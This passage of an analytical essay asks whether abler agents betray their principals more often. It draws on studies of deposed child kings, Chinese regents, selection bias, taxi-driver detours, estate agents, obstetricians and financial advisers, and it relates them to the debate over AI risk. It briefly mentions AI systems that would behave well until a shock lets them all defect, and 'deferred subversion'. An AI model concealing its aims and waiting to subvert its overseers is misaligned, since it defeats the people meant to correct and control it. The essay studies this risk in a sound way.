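Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, measured depositions directly and estimated how they varied with the ruler's age. They studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and counted a ruler as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war. About a third of the rulers met one of these ends. The proportion depended heavily on how the crown passed from one person to the next:

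| Succession rule | Rulers | Share deposed | Average age at accession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 26 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 30 |
| Next brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 35 |

Kokkonen and Sundell explain the pattern by how long an heir can wait for the throne. A son can expect to outlive his father and rule for many years, but a brother close to the ruler's age may never rule unless he overthrows him. When rulers are elected, there is no impatient heir, but the nobles are unsure whether anyone will reward their loyalty once the ruler dies.

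The table also shows why simply comparing young and old rulers would be misleading. Succession rules that favored eldest sons produced both younger kings and safer thrones, so boys could look safe merely because they tended to rule in countries with those rules. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared rulers of different ages while holding constant the succession rule, whether the state had a parliament, its branch of Christianity, foreign threats, how long the state had existed, the ruler's relation to his predecessor and the general trend over time.

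Kokkonen and Sundell found that each additional year of age at accession raised the yearly risk of deposition by about 2%. If that rate applies at every age, a king who inherited at thirty faced about one and a half times the risk of one who inherited at ten, at the same point in their reigns. They suggest that nobles were more loyal to a young king because he could reward them for decades. So the best available estimate goes against the idea that children were in more danger.

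This estimate is shaky, however. When Kokkonen and Sundell switched to an older reference work's list of depositions, which leaves out most murders and deaths in civil wars, the effect of age shrank in most versions of their analysis and was no longer statistically clear. They also assumed that each year of age has the same effect, so that the difference between five and fifteen matters as much as the difference between thirty-five and forty-five. Most of the rulers were adults, so the result mostly reflects them.

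The estimate also covers whole reigns, and a boy king who reigns for long is an adult for most of that time. Suppose that adults who inherit face a 2% risk of deposition every year. A boy who inherits at eight might face 4% a year until he is eighteen and 0.5% a year for the next twenty years. Over thirty years his risks add up to less than the adult's, so he would appear safer, even though his annual risk as a child was twice the adult's. Kokkonen and Sundell did not estimate a separate risk for minors, so their result cannot rule this out.

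Another of Kokkonen and Sundell's findings suggests that boy rulers should have been in more danger. Rulers whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to lose the throne as rulers whose sons did. A ten-year-old has no son, so his heir is a brother, uncle or cousin, who may also be governing for him. Wang (2018), who compared over a thousand monarchs in Europe and China, likewise found that male heirs made palace coups less likely. But Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that cause and effect could be reversed in their comparison of brothers and sons, because a king who fell early may not have had time to father a son.

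Relatives could also protect a ruler. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 27 European monarchies, found that male relatives mainly reduced the risk of deposition by people outside the family, while female relatives also reduced the risk from inside it. This suggests that a boy was safer with his mother in charge than with his uncle, regardless of which was cleverer.

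### Regents in China

In *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, Chen and Lin (2026) cover 1,948 rulers of 448 states between 1046 BCE and 1911 and find that 35.7% died unnaturally. That is about 29 such deaths per thousand years of rule, almost three times Eisner's murder rate for European rulers. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the Chinese one includes forced suicides and killings by invading armies. Peasant rebels caused only 1.4% of the deaths, and relatives, trusted ministers and invaders caused the rest.

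Chen and Lin report that a ruler was more likely to die this way if he relied on a regency of ministers when he came to the throne. This is some of the best evidence that a wide gap is dangerous, and it doesn't contradict the European estimate, which concerns age rather than who governed. But it doesn't establish that the regents killed these rulers, since invaders may also have taken advantage of a child being on the throne. Ministers may also have been more likely to take charge when a dynasty was already in trouble.

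*Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025), a study of underage emperors and their regents, finds that female regents made young emperors' rule more stable, and explains why the choice of regent might matter so much. A young emperor cannot guarantee that he won't purge his father's ministers once he grows up, and they cannot guarantee that they won't overthrow him first. Chinese custom protected a female regent from purges and discouraged her from taking the throne, so she had less to fear from the boy and less to gain by removing him.

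Regents did not always follow custom. Wu Zetian, who had governed through her sons, made herself emperor in 690. Three centuries later Empress Liu, the first regent of the Song dynasty, rejected any comparison with Wu. But *Women Rulers in Imperial China* (2013) describes her wearing the emperor's robes at a sacrifice in the last year of her life. She governed until her death in 1033, when the emperor was in his early twenties. In the neighboring state of Xia, three children in a row inherited the throne between 1048 and 1099, a period that *Child Emperor vs Empress Dowager* (2020) describes as full of court intrigue and poison plots.

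Children's reigns could also go badly without anyone overthrowing the child. *Minor monarchs* (2024), an economic study of imperial China, links child emperors to revolts and other signs of dynastic crisis. A crisis might itself kill an emperor and leave a child on the throne, so the study also uses cases in which the previous emperor died early of natural causes. The link still holds, and it is stronger in later centuries, when emperors had more administrative power relative to the civil service.

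If officials were about as able under children as under adults, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the gap in ability between ruler and officials, and it suggests that a wide gap was harmful. It is harder to tell how much of the harm was agency loss. A child cannot lead an army or settle a quarrel between ministers, so even perfectly loyal officials might have governed worse under a child emperor.

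### What nobody recorded about the guardians

None of these studies gives a rate at which guardians deposed children, which would require knowing who was behind each deposition. The sources often leave this unclear. Kokkonen and Sundell note that it is sometimes unclear whether a crown prince or a group of nobles was responsible for a murder. They also treat a regent as the servant of the child in whose name he rules, so they count his taking the crown as a deposition, but not his taking all the power while leaving the child the title. By the same rule, Cixi's confinement of Guangxu would not count, because he kept his title until he died ten years later.

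These studies also do not measure the guardian's capability. Records show a ruler's age, but not how skilled the person who governed for him was. A historian could try to grade guardians, but only on what they had done before they took charge. Otherwise, those who took a throne would be rated as cunning because they had succeeded. Mattingly used combat experience to measure the competence of Chinese officers, and it would be easy to look up for medieval guardians too. But it would not separate them very well, because so many of the noblemen who governed for boy kings had fought in a war.

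## Why do a few famous betrayals not settle the question?

A single case can show that something is possible. Richard III showed in 1483 that an English guardian could take a child's throne. One case can also refute a rule that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that rivals always stop an ambitious minister in time.

Robin Hanson was making a claim about averages, which takes more evidence than a few cases. To find out whether abler agents betray more often, a historian needs four counts: able agents who betrayed their principals, able agents who served loyally, and the same two for mediocre agents. Stuart Armstrong's examples of deposed monarchs add a few entries to the first count, if the monarchs' guardians really were able, and so do the people behind Enron and FTX, but these cases add nothing to the other three.

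### Cases chosen for how they ended

Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means picking cases because they had the outcome that needs explaining. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) tested some well-known theories against cases that the original studies had left out.

Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew very fast while their governments kept tight control over workers, and many scholars concluded that controlling labor helps a poor country grow. Geddes tested this by grading developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or strikes never happened, and comparing the grades with growth between 1960 and 1982. Across the developing world, slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. The grades explained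 only 7% of the differences in growth, and countries with tighter control tended to grow slightly more slowly.

When she looked at East Asia alone, the grades explained 56%. East Asia was growing faster than any other region, so choosing countries there had much the same effect as choosing them for their growth, even though a specialist on the region would not have picked them for that reason. A historian can make the same mistake by taking examples from a period when thrones were changing hands anyway. Edward V, for example, lost his throne as a boy during the Wars of the Roses, when adult kings were also being deposed.

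Another of Geddes's tests is closer to the argument about ministers. Theda Skocpol had used the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to argue that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain class structure. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with that structure and counted the times one of them lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory. Seven of these defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia's defeat in 1935 was, in 1952, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat. A study that starts from revolutions would miss those seven defeats, just as a study that starts from betrayals would miss the able ministers who never betrayed anybody.

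Geddes did not claim to have disproved either theory, because her measures were rough and some other factor could be hiding a real effect. She also thought hand-picked cases were good for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes to test. Armstrong's examples are useful for this. Richard took custody of the boy before challenging his right to the throne, so it might be worth checking whether guardians with physical custody were more dangerous than those without it. Carlier and Davidson likewise recommended studying leaders killed by their own guards, to learn what raised the risk and how other leaders protected themselves.

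It isn't always obvious what to compare the betrayals with. Collier and Mahoney note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that arguments about selection bias sometimes get stuck on this question. If a kingdom has had 1,000 ministers, 50 of whom commanded enough soldiers to seize the throne, and ten of those 50 did so, the rate of betrayal is 1% among all ministers and 20% among those who had the chance. A king should consider the 1% figure when choosing a treasurer and the 20% figure when handing over his army.

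### What the record leaves out

Armstrong suggested that readers could find more cases in Wikipedia's list of rulers deposed as children. A commenter pointed out the selection bias, which more cases of this kind would not fix because a list of depositions leaves out the guardians who stayed loyal.

Even a complete count of rulers leaves out the ministers who didn't kill them. In the University of Cambridge summary of Eisner's count, 15% of European monarchs were murdered, which is a rate per king. If each king employed ten senior ministers and exactly one of them was behind each murder, 1.5% of ministers were behind their king's murder. To compare able ministers with mediocre ones, we would also need to know how many of the other 98.5% were able.

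Historians also miss many betrayals, especially in obscure places. Suppose that 400 able ministers serve great courts, 400 mediocre ones serve minor courts, and 10% of each group betray their rulers. If chroniclers record half the betrayals at great courts but only 5% of those at minor courts, historians know of 20 able traitors and 2 mediocre ones. Able ministers then look ten times as treacherous, even though both groups betray their rulers at the same rate.

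Counting the loyal ministers who appear in the same records can repair the comparison:

| Ministers | Traitors | Traitors on record | Loyal | Loyal on record | Traitors as a share of those on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 able, at great courts | 40 | 20 | 360 | 90 | 18% |
| 400 mediocre, at minor courts | 40 | 2 | 360 | 9 | 18% |

Both shares are too high because chroniclers prefer a betrayal to a quiet career, but they are correctly equal. The comparison is accurate only because a betrayal is twice as likely as loyal service to be recorded at both kinds of court. If records survived of only four loyal ministers at minor courts instead of nine, a third of the mediocre ministers on record would be traitors, and mediocre ministers would seem more likely to betray their rulers.

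The percentages in this example are invented, but real records are very uneven. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) looks at 237,000 Wikipedia biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900, 77.9% of whom lived in Europe or North America. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) warns that biographies underrepresent events that did not make anybody famous, which would include most thirty-year careers in a provincial treasury. The problem is worse for earlier periods. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) uses a list of 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, and the only entry for the 750 years between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death.

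An incomplete list of betrayals might still be a fair guide to how bad the worst ones get. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb removes wars at random from a historical list and finds that his estimates for the deadliest wars hardly change. Historians are also unlikely to have missed the biggest wars. But missing betrayals make it hard to tell whether able ministers betray more often, because they are not a random sample. In the example above, 38 of the 58 missing traitors are mediocre.

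Memory may distort the picture further. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names, mixing 19 famous people of one sex with 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Others were asked to recall the names, and they remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 less famous ones. A later experiment with Canadian students found a much smaller effect.

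People can sometimes correct for skewed coverage. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalyzed an American study of how often people think various causes of death occur, together with two replications from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries. In the American data, for example, homicide was less common than suicide but got almost ten times as many reports. Yet only the Americans overestimated dramatic deaths in the same way. Pachur attributes this to people judging such risks mainly from what has happened to people they know. Readers can't correct their view of medieval ministers this way because they have never known any.

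### Larger stakes and stricter hiring

Even with perfect records, comparing agents' losses would be misleading, because principals give abler agents more to look after. If an able treasurer manages 10 million and a mediocre one manages 1 million, and each steals 2%, the able one steals ten times as much. Hanson allows for this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, where he expects losses to grow in proportion to the value at stake.

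Larger stakes can also make betrayal more frequent. Suppose that 20% of agents steal when they manage a large fortune and 5% when they manage a small one, whatever their ability. If 80 out of 100 able agents manage large fortunes and the rest manage small ones, 17 will steal. If only 20 out of 100 mediocre agents manage large fortunes, 8 will steal. The able agents steal about twice as often, but a researcher who compared able and mediocre agents managing fortunes of the same size would find no difference.

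The right comparison depends on what the principal plans to do. If she would entrust the same small fortune to either candidate, ability makes no difference to her risk. If she is hiring a more able agent because she wants to trust him with more, she should expect the higher rate of theft. The extra risk comes from the larger sum, so she could avoid it by handing over less.

Careful hiring can also hide the danger that able agents pose. Suppose 20% of able candidates would betray a king, compared with 10% of mediocre ones. The king investigates the able candidates, rejecting three-quarters of the would-be traitors and none of the loyal ones. He doesn't investigate the mediocre candidates. Of 1,000 able candidates, he appoints 850, and 50 of them (about 6%) betray him, while 10% of the mediocre appointees do. His court records would make able men look safer, even though they would betray him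 twice as often as mediocre men if he couldn't screen them.

Hiring can just as easily make talent look dangerous when it isn't. A king might accept a brilliant man of doubtful character but insist that a mediocre man be honest. All the dishonest men he appoints will then be brilliant, even if honesty and talent are unrelated among the candidates.

Similarly, even a data set of all countries can give the wrong answer if the supposed cause also affects which countries survive, as Waldner and Smith explain in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. Kingdoms whose chief ministers were both dull and disloyal, for example, may not have lasted long enough to keep archives. If so, most of the disloyal ministers in the surviving archives would be clever.

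### The narrow range of human ability

Ministers don't differ very much in ability, which makes a real effect hard to find. Few people reach a royal council without being reasonably clever, and even the cleverest are within the human range. Suppose the dullest ministers score 40 on a scale of ability and the brightest score 60, and every ten points adds one percentage point to the chance of betrayal. If the dullest betray 10% of the time, the brightest do so 12% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a historian would need about 3,800 ministers of each kind, with no errors about who was loyal. The largest study of deposed or murdered rulers in the previous section covers 1,948 rulers in total.

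An effect that small would hardly matter to a king choosing between two men, but it could matter a great deal for an agent far outside the human range. If the same straight line continued, an agent who scored 540 would betray 60% of the time. Nobody knows whether it would continue. The human record is also compatible with a betrayal rate that levels off at 13%, falls because such an agent has nothing to gain from treachery, or rises sharply once the agent no longer has to fear getting caught.

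### When the average is the wrong measure

Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought Hanson had answered the wrong question. Hanson asked whether smarter agents are more dangerous on average, but the commenter wanted to know how likely it was that at least one powerful agent would turn dangerous. The commenter expected smarter agents to produce both bigger successes and more damaging failures.

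Take a mediocre agent who always earns his principal 100, and an able agent who earns 300 but loses 10,000 with probability p. The able agent is worth

300(1 − p) − 10,000p = 300 − 10,300p

on average, which falls below 100 once p exceeds about 1.9%. At p = 1% he looks like a clear bargain, worth 197. But if 200 principals each hire one like him, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them suffers the disaster. That is no reason to avoid able agents if each principal bears only her own loss. If one disaster would ruin everybody, the average for a single principal hides most of what matters.

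The example favors the mediocre agent by assuming that he never makes a costly mistake. If he also loses 10,000 by mistake once in a hundred times, his average drops from 100 to −1. The able agent is then the better choice as long as p is below 2.9%.

Showing that p is below 1.9% takes roughly 150 able agents in a row with no disaster. If n agents have served without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that risk a clean record would still happen 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died from their new operations. Fifty clean careers wouldn't be enough, because there would be a 22% chance of seeing them even if the true risk were 3%, which would make the able agent a net loss.

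A single disaster is equally weak evidence that able agents are dangerous. If one of thirty able agents ruins his principal, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 0.1% to 17%, so an able agent could be an excellent choice or a terrible one.

A principal need not demand 95% confidence to hire someone. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in making a decision, and that it is better to state openly what one believed before seeing the data. If she began by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, she would estimate the risk at 1 in n + 2 after n clean careers, and would choose the able agent after 50 of them. Another common starting point, which statisticians also regard as neutral, puts more weight on very high and very low risks. With that one, she would need only 25 clean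 careers. The evidence and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so the answer depends heavily on an assumption she cannot get from the record of clean careers.

All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent, and betrayals often aren't. If 150 ministers served under the same strong dynasty, they may have behaved well because the dynasty was strong, and they might all have behaved differently in a civil war. Christiano's influence-seeking systems are an extreme version of this, because they would behave well until a shock gave them all the same opportunity. We could learn almost nothing about them from a long record in quiet times.

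### Whether the models fit

Hanson objected that a few examples prove little about averages. A reader replied that the issue was whether the standard models, which assume enforceable contracts, were relevant to cases like Armstrong's, not how many counterexamples there were.

A single betrayal used in this way doesn't have to be typical. A model of shop prices may leave out the police, but it works only where customers can't walk off with the goods. Seeing widespread looting in one town is enough to show that the model doesn't apply there. Another commenter made a similar distinction between a model that merely leaves out laws and institutions and one whose predictions depend on them.

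When Carlier and Davidson called the models brittle, Hanson answered that there were thousands of complaints about economic theory resting on unproven assumptions, and that anyone could make the same complaint about any theory in any field. One reader objected that the complaint doesn't apply equally to every theory, because physics is good enough to send a probe to a distant planet. Carlier and Davidson replied that economic models could be useful, but that the existing ones described different situations and that small changes in their assumptions could change the results a lot.

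The earlier salesman example supports them, since extra skill could either help or hurt the shop owner. Someone who knows only that the next salesman is smarter can't tell which will happen. Hanson's answer to generic objections doesn't address this specific one.

But if the models don't fit, Hanson only loses a piece of evidence. It doesn't follow that losses grow. In the same way, we can't work out what bread costs in the looted town from the fact that the price model fails there.

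*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that economists' agency models fit AI agents rather well, because these agents have the two features the models were built for, hidden information and goals that differ from the principal's. It adds that AI researchers recently coined new names, such as "deferred subversion", for things economists had already defined. Economists' concepts could well apply to AI even if their finding of modest losses does not, because that finding also depends on how well the principal reasons and what she can enforce.

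### Who has to make the case?

Hanson placed the burden of argument on his critics, noting that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principals and agents. But a large literature that reports no effect is good evidence only if the researchers would have noticed one. Armstrong made this point in the comments on his own post, writing that "has not found" is compatible with nobody ever having modeled the problem.

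Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that smarter agents cause much larger losses, then learns that economists have not reported such an effect. Her estimate should fall to 9% if economists would have discovered the effect 90% of the time, but only to 44% if they would have discovered it 20% of the time. Economists have rarely modeled principals who reason less well than their agents, so the 20% discovery rate is probably nearer the truth for large gaps in reasoning. The 90% rate is more reasonable for the effects of hidden effort or noisy results, which economists have studied for decades.

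There is a better argument for putting some of the burden of proof on Christiano. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, pointed out that since the industrial revolution people have relied on a growing number of imperfect measures and pursued them ever harder, while life has kept getting better. Anyone who expects the same process to make people worse off should explain what will change. Christiano's explanation is that the fixes will eventually become too complicated for people to understand. Whether that happens depends on the capability gap, and we can't determine it from two centuries of experience with human agents.

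The burden of proof also depends on what someone wants to do. Hanson was mostly arguing about research spending. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that people will know more about the problem later and that money spent on it now has other uses, so spending it now requires a compelling reason. It is fair to ask people who want that money to justify it.

A principal deciding whether to give an agent control that she can't take back faces a different decision. If she waits, she usually goes without some of the agent's help for a while, but if she trusts the wrong agent, she could lose everything. She has good reason to ask for evidence that the risk is low, and a lack of proof that smarter agents are worse is not such evidence. Someone could agree with Hanson that large spending on AI risk was premature in 2019 and still, without contradiction, refuse to hand over that kind of control.

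## What do clients lose when experts know more than they do?

Medieval chroniclers recorded the betrayals that caught their attention, but economists who study taxi drivers or estate agents can observe honest transactions as well as dishonest ones. They can also compare well-informed clients with poorly informed ones, which changes the capability gap while the expert's ability stays about the same. Child kings offered a similar comparison, but England had only six of them.

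Much of this research concerns services that the client cannot judge even afterward, which economists call credence goods. If a mechanic says a car needs new brakes, the owner usually can't tell afterward whether it needed them, or even whether the mechanic fitted them.

### Passengers who seem lost

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers around Athens in groups of three. The passengers in each group took separate taxis from the same place to the same destination, a minute or two apart. One named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Hidden GPS loggers recorded the routes, so the researchers could measure any detour and calculate the correct fare for the distance driven.

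The group took 348 rides, and most drivers were honest. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) reports that passengers who said they were strangers went on detours about twice as long as the locals did, whichever language they spoke. About one in five of the English speakers also paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with about 5% of the others.

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) estimated the cost to passengers in a working paper on the first 174 rides. On average, locals paid 4% more than the cheapest ride in their group of three, Greek strangers 9% more and English speakers 19% more. An English speaker thus paid about 14% more than a local for the same trip, or a little under €2 on an average fare of €12. That loss is small for a passenger who might otherwise have to carry a suitcase across an unfamiliar city.

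The kind of cheating depended on what the passenger seemed not to know. Taxi fares are the same all over Greece, so a driver could expect a Greek from out of town to know the fares but not the streets. Drivers took these passengers on detours as long as the foreigners', but were not clearly more likely to give them a false bill than they were to give one to a local. If drivers had cheated strangers only because they seemed less likely to complain or become regular customers, out-of-town Greeks should have received more false bills as well as longer detours.

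The same experimenters took turns in all three roles, so the drivers were responding to what they thought the passenger knew. Balafoutas therefore recommends mentioning a fictitious doctor in the family when seeking treatment, or learning a few technical terms before visiting a mechanic.

Cheating also depends on who the driver is. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that New York taxi drivers take detours either almost always or almost never. The loss to a passenger who doesn't know the city is therefore more a risk of a large detour than a small, regular surcharge.

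Dishonest drivers may target rich passengers as well as ignorant ones. *Overtreated By Taxi Drivers* (2025) matches trips from hotels with trips from nearby homes to the same destination at similar times. The hotel trips were longer and cost more, as one would expect if drivers cheat visitors. But trips from luxury homes were also longer than trips from nearby public housing, and rich residents presumably know their city as well as poor ones do. Drivers may think rich passengers care less about the fare. In Athens, it seemed in the first 174 rides that passengers who looked rich were treated worse, but the published study found no effect of apparent income.

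### Experts as their own clients

An estate agent selling his own house has the same skill as when he sells a client's, but no conflict of interest. Comparing the two kinds of sale therefore comes close to measuring agency loss directly. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that houses owned by agents sold for 3.7% more than other houses with similar recorded features, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Commission-based pay would lead us to expect this, because an agent keeps the whole gain from waiting for a better offer only when the house is his own.

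If an agent sells a client's house for 300,000, the agent would have got about 311,000 for it as the owner. After a 2% commission, the client keeps 294,000. She would do better without an agent only if she could sell the house herself for more than that, which is about 5.5% below the 311,000. Some owners could probably do so, but Levitt and Syverson did not compare clients with people who sold without an agent.

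Part of the 3.7% may not be an agency loss, because agents might also own better-kept houses or be in less of a hurry to move. But the difference was larger where agents had a greater information advantage, which upkeep alone would not obviously explain.

Doctors who give birth provide a different comparison because the client is an expert. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, identified about 3,300 physicians among some 580,000 first-time mothers in California. They compared these physicians with other mothers from families with at least one college graduate, adjusting for age, income and medical risks. In most hospitals, obstetricians usually earned more from a cesarean section than from a vaginal birth.

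In those hospitals, about 29% of mothers who were not physicians had a cesarean. The rate was about two percentage points lower among comparable mothers who were physicians. The whole difference came from cesareans that began after labor had started, when a mother has little chance to get a second opinion.

About 15% of the mothers gave birth in hospitals owned by a health insurer, which paid most of its doctors a salary and bore the cost of cesareans itself. The cesarean rate in these hospitals was almost five percentage points lower than elsewhere for mothers who were not physicians, but about the same for mothers who were. The obstetricians' incentives therefore seem to have changed treatment only for patients who could not judge it for themselves.

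Where cesareans paid more, mothers who were physicians also had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers, and their hospital charges were 2.6% lower. At insurer-owned hospitals, mothers who were not physicians had fewer cesareans but more serious tears and heavy bleeding, so some may have had too few cesareans rather than too many.

In Texas, physicians whose specialty had some relevance to childbirth had a cesarean rate about four percentage points below that of non-physicians, while for physicians in other specialties the difference was only about one point. Colleagues treating doctors better in general would not explain why the difference varied by specialty. Physicians also had fewer cesareans than other patients of the same obstetrician, so choosing a better obstetrician does not fully explain the difference.

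Johnson and Rehavi use a simple model to explain how a patient's knowledge protects her. In it, the obstetrician knows whether an operation is needed but not whether the patient can judge this for herself. A patient who understands the medicine will refuse a needless operation and think less of the obstetrician for suggesting it. The obstetrician weighs that risk against the extra income from operating on someone who doesn't understand.

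Suppose a patient's need for surgery runs from 0 to 100, and surgery is best for anyone at 50 or above. Let p be the chance that the patient understands this, and let the extra income matter as much to the obstetrician as 10 points of the patient's approval. In the simplest version of the model, the obstetrician recommends surgery to anyone whose need is above 50 − 5(1 − p)/p.

| Chance that the patient understands | Need at which the obstetrician recommends surgery |
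|---|---|
| 90% | 49 |
| 50% | 45 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 10% | 5 |

When half the patients understand, the others are fairly safe too, because the obstetrician can't tell who understands. The threshold falls much faster once hardly anyone does. A conscientious obstetrician would stop well short of the threshold in the last row, and Johnson and Rehavi note that concern for the patient's welfare would change the amount of unnecessary surgery but not the pattern. If other experts behave like this, a study of clients who know a little could greatly underestimate the losses of clients who know nothing.

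### Which clients dishonest advisers find

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. An earlier version of the paper (2016) covers about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. The median settlement with a client was $40,000. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The share of advisers with a misconduct record has not fallen much since. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) puts it at one in fifteen, and at one in six in certain regions and firms.

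Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers than at firms with very wealthy or professional clients. It was also more common in counties where people were older, less educated and richer. Egan and colleagues think some firms specialize in clients who don't know that an adviser's disciplinary record is public, or how to read it, but they call this evidence inconclusive. The evidence is weaker than that from Athens because it compares different firms and places, not how the same advisers treat different clients. Rich counties could also have more misconduct because clients there have more money to take.

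Records of misconduct include only what somebody noticed. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, observe that households with little financial knowledge are the least likely to detect misconduct. These households may therefore suffer an even larger share of misconduct than the records show.

Reuter and Schoar also point out that these households are more likely to benefit from advice, potentially even from an adviser with a conflict of interest, because they might invest very badly on their own. A made-up example shows how a client who loses more to her adviser can still gain more by hiring him. The figures are yearly returns after fees.

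| Client | Alone | With a biased adviser | With a loyal adviser | Agency loss | Gain from hiring the biased adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little | 1% | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Knows a lot | 4.5% | 4% | 5% | 1 point | −0.5 points |

The first client keeps her savings in a bank account unless someone persuades her to invest. A regulator who looked only at agency losses would worry most about her and might drive her adviser out of business, which would leave her worse off. The second client loses less to the adviser but should not have hired him.

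### Advisers who believe their own bad advice

Clients also lose money to experts who are honest but wrong. One way to tell whether bad advice is honest is to see whether the experts follow it themselves. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero compared the investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers recommended frequent trading, funds that had recently done well, and expensive managed funds instead of cheap index funds, which hold a whole market. They invested their own money the same way and kept doing so after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade.

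Suppose an index fund returns 6% a year, a client earns 4%, and her adviser earns 4.2% on his own savings. The client trails the index fund by 2 points, but a loyal adviser with the same beliefs would have earned her only 0.2 points more, and that is the agency loss. The other 1.8 points come from the adviser's mistaken beliefs, and a more capable adviser could recover them.

Whether he would recover them depends on how he is paid. If he earns a commission on the expensive fund, learning that the index fund is better gives him a choice he didn't know he had. If he keeps recommending the expensive fund, he is now betraying the client rather than making an honest mistake. She still gets 4%, but her agency loss rises from 0.2 points to 2 because a loyal adviser with his knowledge would recommend the index fund. If he recommends the index fund, she gains the full 2 points.

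Checking what advisers do with their own money can't rule out that their company's interests shaped their advice. A company that profits from expensive funds has good reason to hire people who believe in them, and people may find it easy to believe in a product their salary depends on. Such advisers would buy the funds themselves and pass the test. Ending commissions might then improve the advice eventually, but it would not immediately correct anyone's beliefs.

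Error is a much less likely explanation in the other markets. Balafoutas and colleagues chose taxis partly for this reason. A mechanic who replaces a sound part may be cautious or incompetent, but a driver who doesn't know the way should get just as lost with a local passenger. An obstetrician who honestly misjudged when to operate would have no reason to misjudge differently when the patient was a doctor. Estate agents got better prices for their own houses than for their clients', so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

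### Who keeps the gains from skill?

A client may gain nothing from hiring an expert, even one who is brilliant and honest. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Berk and Green explain how this can happen to investors in a skilled manager's fund. A good manager finds a limited number of bargains, so the more money he has to invest, the less each additional dollar earns. Investors see his past success and keep giving him money until his fund does no better, after fees, than an index fund.

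Suppose a manager could beat the index by 5% a year with a very small fund, and that this advantage shrinks by one percentage point for every 100 million he manages. His fee is 1%. Investors keep joining until the fund reaches 400 million, where his advantage equals his fee. A more skilled manager starts with an advantage of 9%.

| Manager | Advantage with a very small fund | Final size of the fund | Advantage before fees | Clients' gain after fees | Manager's yearly fees |
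|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 400 million | 1% | 0 | 4 million |
| Brilliant | 9% | 800 million | 1% | 0 | 8 million |

Both managers' clients earn what an index fund would have given them. If we ignore the managers' own costs, a loyal manager with the first manager's skill would have closed the fund at 250 million and left his clients 6.25 million a year better off. One with the second manager's skill would have closed it at 450 million and left them 20.25 million a year better off. By this measure, the agency loss is more than three times as large with the smarter manager, but nobody has deceived his clients and they are no worse off. The radar contractor whose cheaper method brought the ministry no savings was in much the same position as these managers.

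Later measurements support the first part of this argument better than the second. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, estimated that the average fund's skill was worth about $3.2 million a year. They also found that differences in skill lasted as long as ten years and that better managers collected more in total fees. So skilled managers seem to exist and to profit from their skill.

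But clients on average may end up behind the market. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that American stock funds together earned about the market return before costs, so their investors trailed the market by roughly the amount of those costs. Few managers had enough skill to cover their costs. The two studies partly disagree because Fama and French compare funds with benchmarks that have no costs, whereas Berk and van Binsbergen compare them with index funds that people could actually have bought. Either way, the investors who fall behind have mostly paid for skill that their managers didn't have, so the shortfall is not evidence that abler managers do more harm.

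Clients of other experts can keep much more of the value that skill adds. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) describe an American housing market with fixed commission rates, in which inexperienced estate agents have a large share of the business, especially after prices boom. If every agent charges 2%, an owner who finds one skilled enough to add 10,000 to the price keeps 9,800 of it. An estate agent can take on a new client without making anyone else's house worth less, whereas a new client in a fund reduces the return for everyone already in it. An owner's main difficulty is finding the skilled agent, since good and bad agents charge the same commission.

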